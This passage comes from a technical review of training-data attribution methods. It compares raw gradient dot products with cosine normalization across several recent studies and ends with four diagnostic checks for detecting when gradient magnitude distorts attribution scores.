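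To find out what determined the original rankings, they replaced the AIME references with unrelated solutions of similar length and loss. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the AIME ranking, so most of the order had little to do with AIME. Adjusting the scores for length, loss and gradient norm still left a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79. Removing the average and the 50 strongest directions reduced it to 0.28.

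These results support the earlier finding from music models that shared directions can produce repeated lists even when a score ignores gradient size. But the more varied lists brought little measurable benefit. When scores used direction alone, average AIME accuracy was 33.9% with the original gradients and 34.4% after the correction, a difference well within the noise.

### Choosing examples to rewrite

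Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used attribution to decide which training examples to change. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They ranked instruction-tuning data by its influence on this behavior, selected 2.5% of it, replaced the responses in those examples, and retrained the model. The new responses declined to answer in one version and encouraged answering in the other.

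In a comparison on OLMo2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, they selected examples in nine ways:

- EK-FAC influence, by its signed value or its absolute value
- TRAK
- the gradient dot product
- gradient cosine
- gradient norm alone
- the example's loss
- a measure of how strongly the model's internal state indicates that a question is unanswerable
- random selection

The two versions of EK-FAC influence had the strongest and most lasting effects. When the new responses declined to answer, most of the other methods stayed much closer to random selection. When the new responses encouraged answering, the measure of unanswerability did better early in training, but its advantage faded.

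The original OLMo2-1B declined 35% of the unanswerable test questions. Rewriting random examples raised the rate to 39%. Rewriting the examples that EK-FAC influence ranked most helpful raised it to 43%, and rewriting those ranked most harmful raised it to 49%.

Neither gradient norm nor loss matched EK-FAC influence, so size alone does not explain its success here, unlike in the planted-word experiment. The dot product and cosine did not match it either. The curvature correction therefore seems to matter more than the choice between dot product and cosine, although the comparison covers only one model.

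The experiment doesn't test whether the scores predict how the original examples affected the model, because rewriting a response gives the example a new gradient. Rewriting may also help most where the old response was wrong. Luo and colleagues also tried deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight, and influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

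### Do raw and unit-norm gradients agree?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how similar the scores from 12 methods are, rather than testing each score on a task. The methods included raw gradients, unit-norm gradients, Adam-adjusted gradients and influence functions. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

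They measured agreement in three ways. The first measures whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other. The second is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for a given test document. The third tests whether the difference between the scores of two random training documents under one method predicts which of them ranks higher under the other.

Gradient-based methods agreed strongly on the first and third measures but less on full rankings. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods of the same kind are partly interchangeable, especially when a user only needs to know which of two examples matters more.

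Some of the pairwise agreement between raw and unit-norm gradients is automatic because their scores always have the same sign. The two methods must agree on any pair with one positive and one negative score, which is about half of all pairs if half the scores are positive. Chance agreement on half of the remaining pairs would bring the total to 75%, even if the two methods ordered scores of the same sign in unrelated ways.

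The third measure is also more lenient than a rank correlation because it fits a separate prediction rule for each test document. The rule can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable from each other.

The study measures only agreement, so it doesn't show whether raw or unit-norm gradients give more accurate attributions. A random sample of 1,000 documents will also contain few of the rare outliers that can top the rankings in a collection of millions.

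### Training a model to raise the score

The choice also matters when a model is trained to increase the score, because it can learn to produce larger gradients. In *CompassPlay* (2026), one model proposes problems for another to solve, and gradient alignment serves as a reward for the proposals. The paper compares two runs with the same random seed, one using the dot product and the other cosine. On problems unlike the training data, the dot product led for much of the run, but its results peaked midway and then declined, while those of cosine kept improving. Over the last quarter of training, cosine averaged 58.3% accuracy on familiar kinds of problem and 48.1% on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot product. With only one run each, these gaps could be due to chance.

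*Nexus* (2026) describes a similar problem in pretraining, where its method rewards a model for having similar gradients on different data. Multiplying the loss by $k$ multiplies every gradient by $k$ and every dot product by $k^2$. Doubling the loss this way therefore quadruples the reward without aligning the gradients any better. In the paper's experiment, the dot-product version reduced the pretraining loss much more slowly than ordinary training with Adam, so the final method uses cosine.

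Neither study concerns attribution, and a fixed training set cannot change in response to scores. But if data owners were paid according to their attribution scores, they would have a similar incentive to submit examples with large gradients.

### Why the results differ

How unequal the norms are explains part of the disagreement. For training examples with positive scores, the logarithm of the dot product is the logarithm of the cosine plus the logarithm of the training norm, plus a constant for the test input. If cosine and norm are independent, the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores is

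$$\frac{s_c}{\sqrt{s_c^2+s_n^2}},$$

where $s_c$ and $s_n$ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of the cosines and norms.

Suppose the cosines typically differ from their average by a factor of 3. If the norms differ from theirs by a factor of 1.2, the correlation is 0.99 and normalization changes little. The correlation falls to 0.71 if the norms also differ by a factor of 3, and to 0.43 if they differ by a factor of 10.

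Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee similar top lists, as the maximum inner product search on music vectors showed.

Cosine generally helps more when gradient norms vary widely between examples. Norms varied modestly in Lee and colleagues' reasoning data, where adding magnitude made no clear difference. In the instruction data for LESS, norms fell steeply as examples got longer, and cosine clearly beat the dot product. Normalizing gradients to unit length also brought a large gain in TrackStar's ablation. The exception is Yu and colleagues' test, where the imbalance was between tokens and cosine alone barely helped.

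The tests also measure different things. The step-level test with the planted word measured how well a method found the steps in which the model trained, which can be identified from gradient size. Selecting training data requires thousands of examples that work well together, so a few misplaced outliers do little harm. An explanation of a single output may show only the top five examples, so one outlier can take up a fifth of it.

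### Four checks

These experiments suggest four ways to find out whether gradient size is distorting a particular set of scores. The first two need no retraining.

1. Count the different examples in the top lists of many unrelated test inputs, and compare the count with that of random lists. For 100 inputs with ten places each and 100,000 training examples, random lists would contain about 995 different examples. A much lower count shows that examples recur, but not why. LESS uses cosine, yet in Lee and colleagues' tests its selections for two different mathematics targets had roughly three-quarters of their examples in common. A high count doesn't prove quality either. A method called TAROT had less overlap between targets than DeGMatch, but its selections produced less accurate models.

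2. Measure the rank correlation between gradient norms and the absolute values of the scores, since a large norm can raise or lower a score. It also helps to compare the typical norm, length and loss of the top-ranked examples with those of the whole dataset. A low correlation does not rule out a shared direction, so replacing the test inputs with unrelated ones of similar length and loss, as Lee and colleagues did, is a useful addition.

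3. Rank the examples by gradient norm alone and put this ranking through the same test as the others. If it does as well, the test provides no evidence that the method has found examples related to the test input. Nautiyal also recommends working out in advance the best score that any method could reach. Within the early steps of the planted-word experiment, that limit was only about 0.11 above chance, so even a perfect method would have had little room to stand out.

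4. Run the whole procedure with and without normalization, keeping everything else the same, and retrain several times for each version. One run is not enough, as the two nearly identical length corrections in *DeGMatch* show. The average over runs can also miss something. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe a small regression task in which removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.
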